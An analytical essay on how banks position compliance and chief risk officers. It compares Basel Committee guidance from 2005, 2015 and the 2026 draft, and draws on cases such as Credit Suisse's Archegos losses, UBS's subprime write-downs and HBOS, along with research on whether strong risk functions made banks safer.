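Compliance officers can be independent and still work closely with the business, as the Committee wanted them to do so that they would hear of problems early. An officer who sits with the sales staff learns about a new product before its launch, but she may also come to see it as they do. The Committee described the four elements as safeguards that should keep the function effective despite this closeness.

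The safeguards are weakest against senior managers. Under the 2005 paper, senior managers set up the compliance function and receive its regular reports. The paper does not bar them from dismissing its head, provided they inform the board and the supervisor. If senior managers are behind a breach, compliance officers' main protection is the right to approach the board. This gap is significant because American sentencing rules treat crimes involving senior managers as especially serious.

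### Stronger protection for the chief risk officer

In July 2015 the Basel Committee replaced its 2010 guidance on corporate governance with principles that put more emphasis on how banks govern risk. Principle 6 calls for an independent risk management function under a CRO, with enough stature, resources and access to the board. Principle 9 makes the board responsible for establishing the compliance function, a task the 2005 paper had given to senior management. It also calls for the function to be independent of management and to report directly to the board as appropriate.

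The 2015 principles also tightened the rule on pay for all control functions. Banks should set the pay of control staff independently of any business line those staff oversee, and judge them mainly on how well they meet their own objectives. For a compliance officer, these might include completing the year's tests on time.

The Committee described the CRO's position in much more detail than the head of compliance's. The table combines the 2015 principles with the 2005 paper, which remained in force.

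| | Chief risk officer | Head of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Seniority | A senior manager, at large, complex and internationally active banks and at others whose risks justify it | An executive or senior staff member, who may be outside senior management |
| Reporting line | Reports to the board or its risk committee and can meet them without executive directors | Normally reports to senior management, with direct access to the board when necessary |
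| Second post | In principle none: the finance chief, operations chief, chief auditor or another senior manager should not also be CRO | No direct responsibility for a business line; other tasks are acceptable in small banks and units if they create no conflict |
| Appointment and dismissal | The board or its risk committee approves both | The board approves the appointment (2015); the bank informs the board of a departure and the reasons (2005) |
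| Disclosure | The bank announces a removal publicly and discusses the reasons with its supervisor | The bank tells its supervisor about any departure and the reasons, with no public announcement |

Suppose a chief executive wants to get rid of the CRO and the head of compliance because they keep objecting to a profitable business. To remove the CRO, he has to persuade the board or its risk committee, make the removal public and explain it to the supervisor. He can dismiss the head of compliance before informing the board and the supervisor, so the supervisor may well ask awkward questions, but only after she has left.

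The head of compliance has one advantage over the CRO, because the bank must tell its supervisor why she left even if she resigned. The bank has to announce a CRO's departure publicly only if the CRO is removed, so a chief executive could avoid the announcement by pressing the CRO to resign.

The rule on second posts would also have affected Caremark, the health-care company whose chief financial officer served as its compliance officer. At a bank, Principle 6 would generally bar a finance chief from also being CRO. The 2005 paper does not as plainly bar a finance chief from heading compliance. A finance chief usually does not run a business line, so an objection would have to rest on the general rule about conflicts of interest and the Committee's preference for staff who do only compliance.

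### Why the two posts differ

Timing probably explains much of the difference. The Basel Committee wrote its compliance paper in 2005, before the financial crisis, and its governance principles after the crisis, when it wanted to strengthen the oversight of risk. In August 2008 it published *Implementation of the compliance principles*, a survey of how countries had applied the compliance paper, but it did not then revise the paper. In 2026 the Committee still listed the 2005 paper as the only source for its new chapter on compliance.

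The size of the possible losses may also matter, because the Committee exists to protect financial stability. AmSouth's fines and penalties came to roughly a thousandth of Citigroup's exposure to subprime mortgages. Breaches of law can cost far more than AmSouth's did, but bad loans and trading losses are more familiar ways for a bank to run out of capital.

The difference is also defensible in principle. A head of compliance who calls a sale illegal can point to a statute, and an outside lawyer can confirm that she is right. A CRO who thinks a lawful and profitable position is too large has only an estimate and his own judgment, and directors have faced little legal risk in ignoring him since the Citigroup ruling. He therefore needs more support from the bank's own rules.

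This argument is sound for plain breaches of law, but it doesn't cover everything a head of compliance does. She may object to a fee that is 70% likely to be legal, or to a lawful savings product that leaves most customers worse off. In both cases she is opposing profitable business on her own judgment, much as the CRO does, but she is easier to dismiss. The Committee wants banks to observe the spirit of the law as well as its letter, which makes such disputes more likely. It would therefore make sense to require board approval before a bank dismisses either officer.

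The difference also gives banks a reason to place compliance under the CRO. A head of compliance outside senior management must report to a senior manager with no business line, and the CRO qualifies. The head of compliance would then report to someone the chief executive cannot easily remove. But the board might hear about compliance mainly from someone whose first concern is how much money the bank could lose.

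Read literally, Principle 6 still means that in larger banks a head of compliance who is a senior manager should not also serve as CRO, but it does not require the compliance and risk management departments to be separate.

### What the 2026 draft cut and kept

The draft guidelines of February 2026 reorganised 76 documents into 13 modules. The Basel Committee's press release (2026) described the removed content as outdated, duplicate or superseded. The draft covers the CRO and the head of compliance in different modules. The compliance chapter is in the module on internal audit and control. The governance chapter draws on the 2015 principles and the 1998 framework for internal control, according to the Committee's list of sources.

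In the draft compliance chapter, the Basel Committee reduced the ten principles of 2005 to eight by merging three about senior management into one. It dropped the example of a bank that places its whole compliance function within operational risk, but kept the later passage that allows parts of the function to sit within an operational risk or general risk management group. It also kept the rule that compliance staff in a risk department may not need a separate reporting line to the head of compliance. A bank that combines the two functions therefore has somewhat less explicit support than before, but the draft does not forbid it.

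A new sentence describes an independent compliance function as a key part of the second line of defence. Risk management belongs to the same line, so the sentence doesn't require the two functions to be separate either.

The four elements of independence remain as headings, and the rules on pay are almost unchanged. When the head of compliance leaves, the bank still only has to inform the board and the supervisor, which is weaker protection than the CRO had under the 2015 principles.

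Some of the smaller cuts could matter in a dispute. The 2005 paper gave the compliance function the right to seek information and carry out its work "on its own initiative". The draft keeps compliance officers' access to staff and records but omits those words. A manager could argue that officers now need a reason or a request before they open a file, but the argument would be weak because the draft still gives them the right to investigate possible breaches and the Committee said it had not changed existing policy. The draft also omits a general assurance that a bank may follow other sound practices if they show that its compliance function is effective, although banks may still adapt the principles to their size and business.

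The two draft chapters don't fully agree on how separate compliance must be from management. In the governance chapter, the Basel Committee defines control functions as having a responsibility "independent from management". In the compliance chapter, compliance staff normally report to senior management and help it manage compliance risk. A bank can satisfy both if its senior managers receive the compliance reports but cannot change or suppress them.

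The chapters also differ on who manages the risk. The governance chapter makes the compliance function responsible for managing legal risk that arises from breaches. In 2005 the Committee stated as a separate principle that senior managers were responsible for managing compliance risk effectively. That was one of the three principles it merged, and the draft no longer states it so directly. After a serious breach, a business manager could cite the governance chapter to blame the compliance officers, who could reply that their job was to assist.

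The Basel Committee has since closed the consultation and published the comments. In November 2026, the Bank of Japan announced the final text and a new consultation on a technical amendment to the guidelines. The Committee had said it would consider comments on outdated material before finalising the text, so the final wording may differ from the February draft.

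## Reporting lines: compliance under legal, under risk or on its own

A bank can put its compliance staff in the legal department, in the risk management department or in a department of their own. The Basel Committee's texts allow all three. The head of compliance may therefore report to the general counsel (the bank's chief lawyer), the chief risk officer or the chief executive. Her boss will probably influence her budget and pay, and be the first to hear her bad news.

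Large listed companies traditionally put compliance under the general counsel, but by 2016 this was becoming less common. The Practice's *The Chief Compliance Officer* (2016), an article by the law professor Michele DeStefano, cites surveys by PricewaterhouseCoopers and others that found a steady decline over five years in compliance heads reporting to the general counsel. DeStefano gives no percentages and does not discuss reporting to a chief risk officer, so the article does not show how many banks use each arrangement.

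A general counsel told DeStefano that some of the first companies to set up separate compliance departments did so while resolving a scandal. Once enough large companies had followed, the general counsel said, a separate department looked like best practice, and companies without one found it hard to explain why.

### Under the general counsel

DeStefano interviewed 70 general counsels and compliance officers at large American companies, including banks, and came to doubt that compliance should leave the legal department. The general counsel usually has the chief executive's trust. One compliance chief thought that chief executives would go on listening to the general counsel whatever the reporting lines. Compliance officers in the legal department also work beside the people who interpret the law. DeStefano cites research by Robert Rosen, Christine Parker and others, who found that companies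 fear regulators more when a lawyer runs compliance.

The main objection to putting compliance under legal is that the general counsel has to defend the company. Suppose a compliance officer finds that a bank has overcharged 400 customers. She wants to write down how it happened and tell the regulator. If some of those customers are suing, the general counsel has reasons to limit what she writes and who reads it. Rosen and his colleagues also found that lawyers tend to follow their company's attitude to compliance. Where the company had little commitment to it, its lawyers did not promote it and sometimes helped the company resist regulation.

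People also disagree about how separation affects legal privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from courts and investigators if the main purpose was legal advice. Supporters of separation expect it to expose more misconduct, because compliance officers outside the legal department normally can't claim the privilege for their own work. DeStefano thinks it could expose less. When one person is both general counsel and head of compliance, a court may decide that a conversation was mainly about compliance and refuse to protect it. A compliance officer who consults a separate general counsel is more clearly asking for legal advice, so the company has a stronger claim to privilege.

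This is plausible, but DeStefano offers it as a hypothesis and does not count cases. She also accepts that companies under investigation often waive the privilege early, which makes the question less important.

### Under the chief risk officer

Compliance officers in the risk department can use its records of loans, losses and system faults, many of which they need to find illegal charges or missed deadlines. The two groups can also assess risks together. If 200 managers each spend five hours a year on each department's questionnaire, a joint one that takes six hours would save 800 hours a year.

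A chief risk officer (CRO) who oversees compliance may rank compliance problems, such as late replies to complaints, below more expensive financial ones. If compliance officers and credit analysts share a budget, the CRO may also cut compliance posts first, because the cost of a bad loan is easier to estimate than the cost of a compliance failure.

### In a department of its own

A head of compliance with her own department can take a problem to the chief executive or the board without a lawyer or risk manager editing it first. She may also have more authority. One compliance chief who had moved from a legal department told DeStefano that the business can reject lawyers' recommendations. After the move to compliance, when the chief recommended firing someone, managers had to do it unless they had a very good reason not to.

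But DeStefano argues that a new title does not bring influence. Companies often promote one of the general counsel's deputies to run a small department that costs money and earns none. Employees may also stop confiding in compliance officers, who are not obliged to keep secrets and whose conversations are not privileged. The officers would then hear less gossip and probably find problems later.

Lawyers may also come to think that ethics is another department's job. Several compliance officers told DeStefano that lawyers say what a company can do, while compliance officers say what it should do. The general counsels rejected this division and thought they were responsible for both.

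Some of these drawbacks may shrink with time, since general counsels took about thirty years to gain their influence. DeStefano worries more that a company will redraw its organisation chart and change nothing else. In *Creating a Culture of Compliance*, DeStefano proposed that the government reward companies that examine how their employees actually work together.

### The argument for separating compliance from risk

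DeStefano wrote about lawyers, but the general argument for keeping compliance apart from risk management is different:

1. Compliance officers check whether conduct follows rules, while risk managers estimate how much the bank could lose.
2. A bank has to obey the rules, but it can choose how much risk to take.
3. The two jobs require different skills.
4. If the head of one function reports to the head of the other, the senior one can neglect or overrule the junior one.
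5. Therefore each function should have its own head, and neither should report to the other.

The two functions have different subjects, but the same fact can matter to both, as the pension funds' shortage of cash did. When the departments are separate, each may assume that the other has dealt with it. *Credit Suisse Reorgs Risk, Compliance* (2020), a post on Matt Kelly's blog Radical Compliance, suggested that compliance and operational risks were converging so fast that two separate departments couldn't manage them well.

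The contrast between obeying rules and choosing risks matters more to the argument. A manager who routinely weighs losses against profits may start to treat fines as another cost. But the contrast is less sharp where a law leaves the bank to judge the risk, as with money laundering, or where the law's meaning is unsettled. Risk managers may also need some of the compliance officer's firmness, because a risk limit does little good if they raise it whenever a profitable client exceeds it.

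Differences in skill are a good reason to hire specialists. Someone who can tell whether a salesman misled a client may not be able to check a value-at-risk model. But one executive can supervise both kinds of specialist if she knows enough to notice when they are wrong, although that is harder across two fields than in one.

Reporting to the CRO also creates a conflict of interest, since a CRO may not want compliance officers to investigate his own department, but this conflict is smaller than the one between compliance and sales. Separating compliance from risk doesn't remove the problem, because the head of compliance still reports to somebody, and a chief executive judged on profit may have more reason than the CRO to ignore her.

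The argument is therefore a good reason for specialist staff, a protected compliance budget and direct access to the board, but a weaker one for separate heads, because a bank could provide the other three within one department.

### Compliance officers who also report to a business line

Reporting to the managers who earn the bank's money is riskier. In SR 08-8, its 2008 letter on compliance, the Federal Reserve does not prescribe a structure. It encourages large, complex banks to give the central compliance department the final say on compliance matters, and control over the budget and pay of all compliance staff. But it recognises that many of these banks have compliance officers who report to the managers of the business they check. Those officers should also report to the central department, and the bank should meet three minimum standards:

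- **Decisions and disputes.** The central department plays a key role in deciding how to handle compliance matters, and in appointments and pay, especially for senior compliance staff. If it disagrees with business managers, the final decision belongs to the department itself or to senior managers with no business line.
- **Pay.** Compliance officers' pay does not depend on the financial results of the business line.
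- **Extra oversight.** The bank looks for conflicts of interest and supervises the officers' monitoring and testing especially closely.

Suppose a compliance officer on a trading desk wants the bank to drop a client who brings in €5 million a year. The head of the desk can argue with her, but he can't make the final decision or tie her bonus to the lost revenue. The central department should also check her test results especially carefully, because she may have been more lenient with clients her colleagues value.

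These standards allow a bank to place compliance under the CRO, who runs no business line and so could even settle the dispute about the client.

### Credit Suisse merges the functions and splits them again

Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank, combined risk and compliance under one executive for about eight months. In July 2020 its new chief executive, Thomas Gottstein, announced that Lara Warner, the CRO, would run both as chief risk and compliance officer. She had headed compliance for four years before moving to risk in 2019. Lydie Hudson, her successor in compliance, took a new job in sustainability.

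Credit Suisse promised a simpler organisation with less duplication and faster decisions. It had been considering whether to centralise its risk controls because they were too fragmented, according to BloombergQuint's *Credit Suisse’s Gottstein Takes Window of Opportunity for Revamp*. The bank later said that the merger let it prioritise financial and non-financial risks together. The merger was probably also meant to cut costs. It took effect on 1 August as part of an overhaul that the bank expected to save about 400 million Swiss francs a year from 2022, Business Insider reported.

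In March 2021 Credit Suisse froze $10.1 billion of investment funds linked to Greensill, a finance company that collapsed that month. Then Archegos, an investment firm, defaulted and cost the bank about $5.5 billion. In April the bank announced that Warner and the head of its investment bank were stepping down, and it cancelled the executive board's bonuses for 2020 (Credit Suisse, 2021).

Credit Suisse immediately divided Warner's job between an interim CRO and an interim head of compliance, according to East & Partners' *Credit Suisse Overhauls Leadership Team Following Greensill and Archegos Losses* (2021). Halftermeyer's *Credit Suisse names chief compliance officer after twin scandals* reports that the bank then made the split permanent, hiring David Wildermuth from Goldman Sachs as CRO and choosing its own chief auditor, Rafael Lopez Lorenzo, to run compliance from October. Lopez Lorenzo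 had little or no compliance experience, according to finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Names Top Compliance Official*, so a separate department did not guarantee a specialist head. His successor, Nita Patel, reported directly to the chief executive, according to Risk.net's *People moves*.

### What the Archegos report blames

Credit Suisse commissioned separate outside investigations of the two affairs. For its *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), a law firm interviewed more than 80 current and former employees under the supervision of four directors from the bank and its subsidiaries.

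Archegos invested the money of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, and bet on shares mainly through swaps, contracts in which a bank paid Archegos when a share rose and Archegos paid the bank when the share fell. The bank usually bought the share itself to cover its side of the bet. It also took a deposit, called margin, in case Archegos couldn't pay.

In 2019 the bank cut the standard margin, or deposit, on Archegos's swaps from about 20% to 7.5%. The deposit also stayed the same in dollars when the shares rose. Suppose Archegos deposited $7.5 million on shares worth $100 million, and their value rose to $150 million. The bank would pay out the $50 million gain, and the deposit would cover only 5% of the position. If the shares then fell by 20% and Archegos defaulted, the bank would lose $30 million on the shares, or $22.5 million after keeping the deposit.

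Risk managers saw the bank's exposure to Archegos pass the limit they had set. The limit was $250 million in a severe market crash, and by 22 July 2020 the exposure was $828 million. The business asked them to use a milder scenario, in which shares in developed markets fell by 20% instead of 30%. They agreed, but Archegos was still over the limit. In February 2021 they doubled the limit to $500 million, although they had just lowered Archegos's credit rating.

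The bank earned $16 million from Archegos in 2020. On 8 March 2021 a committee of senior managers agreed to ask for another $250 million of margin if talks with Archegos made no progress, although the bank's own proposal to Archegos would have required about $1.3 billion. The bank never collected the $250 million, and between 11 and 19 March it paid Archegos $2.4 billion, mostly gains on Archegos's positions. Archegos defaulted a week later.

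The report mainly blames Prime Services, the unit that dealt with hedge funds. Neither of its two heads thought he was responsible for the American swaps business. The unit's own risk team reported to the unit's management. In 2020 the unit put a salesman in charge of that team who had handled the Archegos account for years and had never worked in risk.

The independent risk managers also failed, because they accepted the unit's excuses and set no deadlines. A junior analyst and his supervisor raised concerns that more senior risk managers did not press. Cost cuts had left both groups short of experienced people. About 40% of the managing directors in risk management left between 2019 and the default. The investigators found no fraud or illegal conduct by the bank's staff and did not blame the design of its controls.

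### Whether the merger contributed

The report does not name the merger as a cause or recommend separating risk from compliance. Its closest criticism is that some managers held too many posts. For instance, the investment bank's CRO was also CRO of the two British subsidiaries that held the swaps, so one person did the work of two independent checkers. The report advises the bank to review such double roles.

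The timing also counts against blaming the merger. The bank had cut the margin in 2019, and Archegos was far over its limits before the merger in August 2020. Warner's double role could still have made things worse. She was then both CRO and head of compliance for the group, and recalled first hearing about Archegos on 24 March 2021, two days before the default. However, the head of the investment bank, who had not taken on compliance, also recalled first hearing about it that day.

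An earlier episode weakens the case for separation more. Hwang's previous firm had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012 and settled allegations of insider trading. In October 2018, when compliance still had its own head, financial crime officers in the United States and Britain who knew about this history decided to suspend the relationship with Archegos, with a view to ending it. The business objected, both teams changed their minds within a week, and the bank kept the relationship without conditions. Credit risk managers had also listed the fraud as a weakness but still raised Archegos's rating twice between 2012 and 2014.

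The report does not cover Greensill, so it cannot settle the matter there, and it has gaps on Archegos. According to Risk.net's *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess*, American rules required the board or chief executive of a swap dealer to review its quarterly risk reports, but the investigators did not discuss this duty. The bank's finance chief, David Mathers, was also chief executive of the two British subsidiaries. If he had read those reports, he might have taken the breaches to a senior risk committee he sat on. A compliance officer could have checked whether anyone was reviewing the reports, even without knowing how much margin Archegos should have paid.

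## Authority: why bank risk functions did not restrain risk-taking before 2008

Credit Suisse's independent risk managers saw that Archegos was over its limit and still let the business continue. Supervisors had found the same problem after the losses of 2007 and 2008. By then, large banks had run separate risk departments for about a decade, partly because the Basel Committee's 1996 amendment required a bank to have one before it could use an internal model.

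Independence protects a risk officer's opinion, but it doesn't give him the power to stop a trade. Suppose the interest-rate desk again wants to hold positions that could lose €52 million, above its €50 million limit. Even if the chief risk officer (CRO) is fully independent of the desk, his ability to stop the trade depends on who grants exceptions, whether the desk has to wait for an answer, and how often the chief executive overrules him.

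The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) compares how 11 large banks and securities firms fared in the second half of 2007. The Group, made up of seven supervisory agencies from five countries, noted that the independence of risk management "was not cited as an issue" at these firms. It thought risk managers needed enough authority as well as independence.

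But weak authority is only one possible explanation for a large loss. The bank may have measured the risk wrongly, staff who understood the risk may have failed to tell the board, or the board may have heard the warning and decided to take the risk anyway. If the CRO believed a faulty measurement, giving him more authority would do little to correct it.

### When a loss is a failure of risk management

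*Risk Management Failures* (Stulz, 2008) argued that a bank can lose a great deal of money even if its risk managers make no mistakes. Stulz, a finance professor, thought many of the newspapers blaming risk management for the crisis in October 2008 did so for the wrong reasons.

His example was Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that lost more than 70% of its capital in 1998. Suppose its managers had known that their trades had a 99% chance of earning 25% over the year and a 1% chance of losing 70%. They would have had an excellent expected return of 0.99 × 25% − 0.01 × 70% = 24.05%. If the loss then occurred, the risk managers would have nothing to correct, because they had described the risk exactly and the partners had chosen to take it.

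If the real chance of the large loss had been 25%, the expected return would have been 1.25%, less than investors could have earned on government bills, and the error would have been disastrous. Stulz argued that we cannot tell from the loss alone which case we are in, since it happened only once.

Stulz overstated this a little. A 70% loss is 25 times as likely in the second case as in the first. Someone who had thought the managers' figure was ten times as likely to be right as wrong should, after the loss, think there is about a 71% chance that it was wrong (25 ÷ 35). But that still leaves a lot of doubt, and Stulz is right that to find out whether risk management failed, an investigator has to look at what people knew when they made the decision and how they used that knowledge.

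Stulz distinguished six kinds of failure:

- mismeasuring a known risk
- leaving a risk out altogether
- failing to communicate the risks to top management
- failing to monitor them
- failing to manage them
- using unsuitable measures.

The table sorts the four explanations by this classification. The remedies in the last column follow from the explanations and are not part of Stulz's list.

| Explanation for the loss | Stulz's classification | Possible remedy |
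|---|---|---|
| The bank underestimated the danger | A risk mismeasured or left out, or an unsuitable measure | Better data, harsher stress tests, caps on the size of positions |
| Some staff understood it, but top managers did not | A failure to communicate | Clearer reports, fewer layers of management |
| Risk officers objected and could not stop it | A failure to monitor or manage | Power to refuse a trade, protection from dismissal |
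| The board understood the risk and accepted it | No failure of risk management | Different directors, or stricter rules from outside |

The explanations can overlap. Before 2007 no bank had data on a fall in house prices while investors held large amounts of subprime mortgage securities, so a risk manager who feared one had to rely on judgment. Stulz asked why a bank would pay for an expensive stress test on a risk manager's hunch if its property experts thought a sharp fall unlikely. He wrote that once the argument moves away from established models, the firm's internal politics begin to affect it. Risk officers therefore have the least influence over new dangers, unless the bank gives them some other source of authority.

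### UBS: a risk that disappeared from the reports

UBS, the largest Swiss bank, wrote off about $42.8 billion between 2007 and mid-2008, far more than most of its competitors. Its biggest source of loss was a type of collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a pool of debts that a bank divides into slices. In this case the debts were mostly securities backed by subprime mortgages. The lowest slices absorb the first losses. The top slice, called super senior, loses money only after the others are wiped out, so rating agencies gave it their highest grade and it paid very little interest. The low interest made it hard to sell, and UBS kept about $50 billion of these slices, on which it lost roughly $21.7 billion.

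*Subprime Crisis* (2008), a report by UBS's supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, concludes that UBS did not know the extent of its exposure until August 2007. UBS hedged many of the super senior slices and then treated them as having no effect on value-at-risk (VaR), so important risk reports left them out. Some of the hedges covered only the first 2–4% of losses. If UBS held $10 billion of such slices with 3% protection and they lost 30% of their value, the hedge would pay $300 million and the bank would lose $2.7 billion on a position that the report to senior managers would have shown as zero exposure.

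UBS did not obviously lack the authority to restrain risk-taking. Its board wanted to catch up with competitors but had a cautious risk appetite. The bank repeatedly refused requests for higher limits and for deal approvals in leveraged finance (lending to companies that already have a lot of debt), where the dangers were familiar. But it put no cap on the face value of most of its CDO positions, because it trusted the ratings and the hedges.

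In its own account, UBS puts more blame on the people. In an April 2008 report to shareholders, the bank admitted that its market risk staff had not sufficiently "challenged" the CDO desk as the desk's subprime holdings grew, according to AFP's *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008). The Irish Times' *UBS blames lax controls for losses* quotes UBS as saying that the investment bank focused on maximising revenue. In 2007 the CDO and mortgage desks asked for higher limits while the bank's analysts were warning about subprime, according to the trade article *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

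The Swiss Federal Banking Commission also described daily pressure from traders, who wanted quick decisions and resented refusals and delays. Risk controllers tended to respond by checking as quickly and sparingly as possible. UBS reviewed some of its large portfolio hedges one at a time, and only after the desk had acquired the CDO slices they were meant to protect. By then an official who disliked the arrangement could hardly say no. UBS could have treated the whole strategy as a new business, which would have required advance approval and might have led to a cap on its size.

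UBS's explanation warrants some caution. The bank's general counsel and internal auditors prepared the underlying report with outside lawyers and accountants, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. Internal audit had examined the investment bank many times without warning about subprime securities, so it was partly describing its own failure. A bank also looks better if it misunderstood a danger than if it knowingly ignored one. However, the Swiss supervisor made its own inquiries, confirmed UBS's findings, and found no evidence that risk controllers had recognised the danger and deliberately ignored it. UBS also kept adding super senior slices in the second quarter of 2007, which is consistent with the bank believing it was safe.

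The supervisor ruled that UBS had breached the Swiss legal requirement of proper business conduct by failing to assess and limit these risks. Bad risk management could therefore be a compliance failure in Switzerland. The ruling was against the bank, and the supervisor took no action against its current directors and managers. Delaware's Court of Chancery, by contrast, dismissed similar complaints against Citigroup's directors as disputes about business risk.

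### Warnings that stopped on the way up

At UBS, internal auditors told a risk committee that losses could quickly destroy the lower slices of a CDO and leave the top slice exposed. The committee asked for a detailed study of whether the investment bank had this problem, but it wasn't ready until after the crisis had begun. Stulz quotes UBS admitting that other reports on its housing exposure were too complicated, out of date or sent to the wrong people.

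Similar delays occurred elsewhere. The Senior Supervisors Group found that managers at some firms raised their concerns with top executives as early as summer 2006, which gave those firms up to a year to sell or hedge while it was still cheap. At others, the discussion reached senior managers only in 2007, when it was becoming too late. Layers of management sometimes delayed or distorted the message, and business units kept useful facts to themselves. At one firm, the managers of a lending business might know that borrowers' standards were slipping while colleagues in other units kept buying the loans.

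*The Corporate Governance Lessons from the Financial Crisis* (Kirkpatrick, 2009), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), attributed the crisis to an important extent to weak corporate governance. *Lessons from the Financial Crisis* (Isaksson, 2009) summarised the OECD's finding that in many cases risk management had failed because of governance procedures, not just inadequate computer models. Information about exposures sometimes did not reach the board or even senior managers. These findings correct accounts that blame only VaR. But "weak governance" can describe a board that never received a warning or one that ignored it, and the two need different remedies.

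Independence can add to the problem if it keeps risk managers away from business managers. In the supervisors' comparison, risk managers at the firms that avoided large losses had authority and independence, and also dealt directly with senior business managers. The two groups had less contact at the firms that struggled. An independent risk department with separate offices, data and meetings may learn about a new strategy months late.

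The supervisors based these findings largely on interviews with senior managers in November 2007, when it was already known which firms had lost money. Managers at successful firms may have remembered their discussions as more candid than those discussions were. The Group described its report as interim, and some firms that looked sound in 2007 could have failed a year later for other reasons.

### Risk officers without standing

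After Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008 and Lehman Brothers failed that September, the Senior Supervisors Group reported in *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009) that the stature and influence of the people who earned revenue "clearly exceeded" those of risk management and control staff. Bonus pools were often a share of revenue, with no deduction for the risks taken to earn it. Traders whose bonuses rose with every deal had a strong reason to contest a risk officer's refusal, and the risk officer had little to gain from upholding it.

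The Group asked 20 large firms to compare their practices with recommendations that official bodies and the industry had published in 2008. All 20 rated themselves fully aligned on governance roles and responsibilities, and 16 did so on the role of the CRO. The supervisors thought the ratings too positive overall. They said a firm can redraw a reporting line quickly and cheaply, and they were not yet convinced that such changes had improved anything. Firms scored themselves much lower on tasks that needed expensive new computer systems, such as identifying concentrations of risk, where only seven claimed full alignment.

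The best-known example of a risk officer who failed to restrain a bank is Paul Moore, who ran the group regulatory risk department at HBOS, a large British mortgage and business lender, until 2004. Lloyds TSB agreed to take over HBOS in September 2008, and the British government then had to put money into both banks. Moore gave written evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee in February 2009. His department oversaw compliance, so his case concerns both compliance and risk management.

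Moore said he had told the board that HBOS was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. He compared the job to trying to slow an oil tanker from a rowing boat. He said the chief executive, James Crosby, then dismissed him and gave the top risk job to a sales manager who had never worked in risk management. HBOS rejected this account, citing an investigation by its auditor, KPMG, that had not supported his claims. Crosby also denied the allegations, but resigned as deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator the day after they became public.

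Moore had an interest in having his version believed, and KPMG earned fees from HBOS. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards later examined the bank more broadly and concluded in *An accident waiting to happen* (2013) that the central risk function had, by design, low status compared with the business divisions. That supports Moore's general picture, but it doesn't show that HBOS would have survived if it had kept him. The bank's largest losses came from lending to companies, much of it for commercial property, while Moore's department dealt mainly with regulation and how staff sold products to customers.

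David Walker, a former banker whom the British government asked to review bank governance, wanted to give CROs some of the protection Moore had lacked. His final report, published in November 2009, recommended that a bank should need its board's agreement to remove the CRO, and that the CRO should have direct access to the chairman of the board's risk committee. The Basel Committee's 2015 principles contain similar protections. But Walker thought bank boards had failed mainly because of how directors behaved, and less because of how banks were organised. Directors had not questioned confident chief executives hard enough, and they could still ignore a warning from a CRO whose job was secure.

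### Boards that accepted the risk

The supervisors divided the 11 firms in their first review into those that recognised the growing risks and reduced them, those that recognised the risks and accepted them, and those that noticed them too late. They did not publish how many firms were in each group.

Stulz argues that risk management did not fail at the firms that knowingly accepted the risk. Their risk managers had measured and reported the danger, and deciding how much risk to take is the board's job. But he expected directors to consider the further damage from a large loss, such as forced sales and the departure of valuable staff and clients.

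This reasoning works well for a hedge fund whose investors can afford to lose, but a large bank can also harm depositors, borrowers and taxpayers, who have no vote on how much risk it takes. Suppose a strategy has a 95% chance of earning a bank's shareholders €1 billion and a 5% chance of wiping out their €8 billion of equity and costing the public another €20 billion. The shareholders expect to gain €550 million (0.95 × €1 billion − 0.05 × €8 billion), but the public expects to lose €1 billion, so the strategy has an overall expected loss of €450 million. A CRO who accurately reports the risk to shareholders has done what Stulz asks, yet the bank still should not go ahead. Giving the CRO more authority won't help much if the CRO is told to protect the shareholders.

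It is hard to establish how often boards made an informed choice before 2008. In the supervisors' second review, several senior managers admitted that their firms had taken different risks from the ones their directors believed the firms were taking. This suggests that many boards did not choose knowingly. But directors who might face lawsuits or lose their seats have reason to say that nobody told them.

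### Whether strong risk functions made banks safer

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tried to measure the effect of a chief risk officer's (CRO's) standing at more than 70 of the largest American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. Their index included whether the bank had a CRO, whether the CRO was an executive officer and among the five best-paid, how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was. Relative pay is an imperfect measure of authority, but a better one than job title.

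The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 days). Banks that scored higher on the index one year had lower tail risk the next. Those that scored high before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it.

Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid studied reporting lines at American banks in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012). Share returns and return on equity held up significantly better in 2007 and 2008 at banks where the chief risk officer reported directly to the board than at banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Ordinary measures of good governance, such as the independence of directors, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results.

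Andrea Beltratti and Stulz found something similar in *The credit crisis around the globe* (2012), which compared the share returns of large banks in many countries from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose boards rated well by the usual standards, which reward attention to shareholders' interests, had lower returns. This fits the idea that some boards took the risks their shareholders wanted. The study did not test the standing of risk officers, so it does not contradict the two American studies.

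These correlations don't prove that powerful chief risk officers (CROs) reduce risk, because cautious banks may be more willing to appoint them. For example, ten cautious banks with powerful CROs might put 5% of their assets into subprime securities, while ten aggressive banks without powerful CROs put in 20%. If the securities lost 30% of their value, the cautious banks would lose 1.5% of their assets and the aggressive banks would lose 6%. A researcher would find that banks with powerful CROs lost a quarter as much, even if no CRO had changed any decision.

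Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of constant differences in culture. This method can't rule out a change that affects both risk-taking and the CRO's standing, as when a new chief executive sells risky assets and promotes the CRO in the same year. Lasting differences between banks do seem to matter. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and Stulz found in *This Time Is the Same* (2012) that banks that did badly in the 1998 crisis tended to do badly again ten years later, even under a different chief executive.

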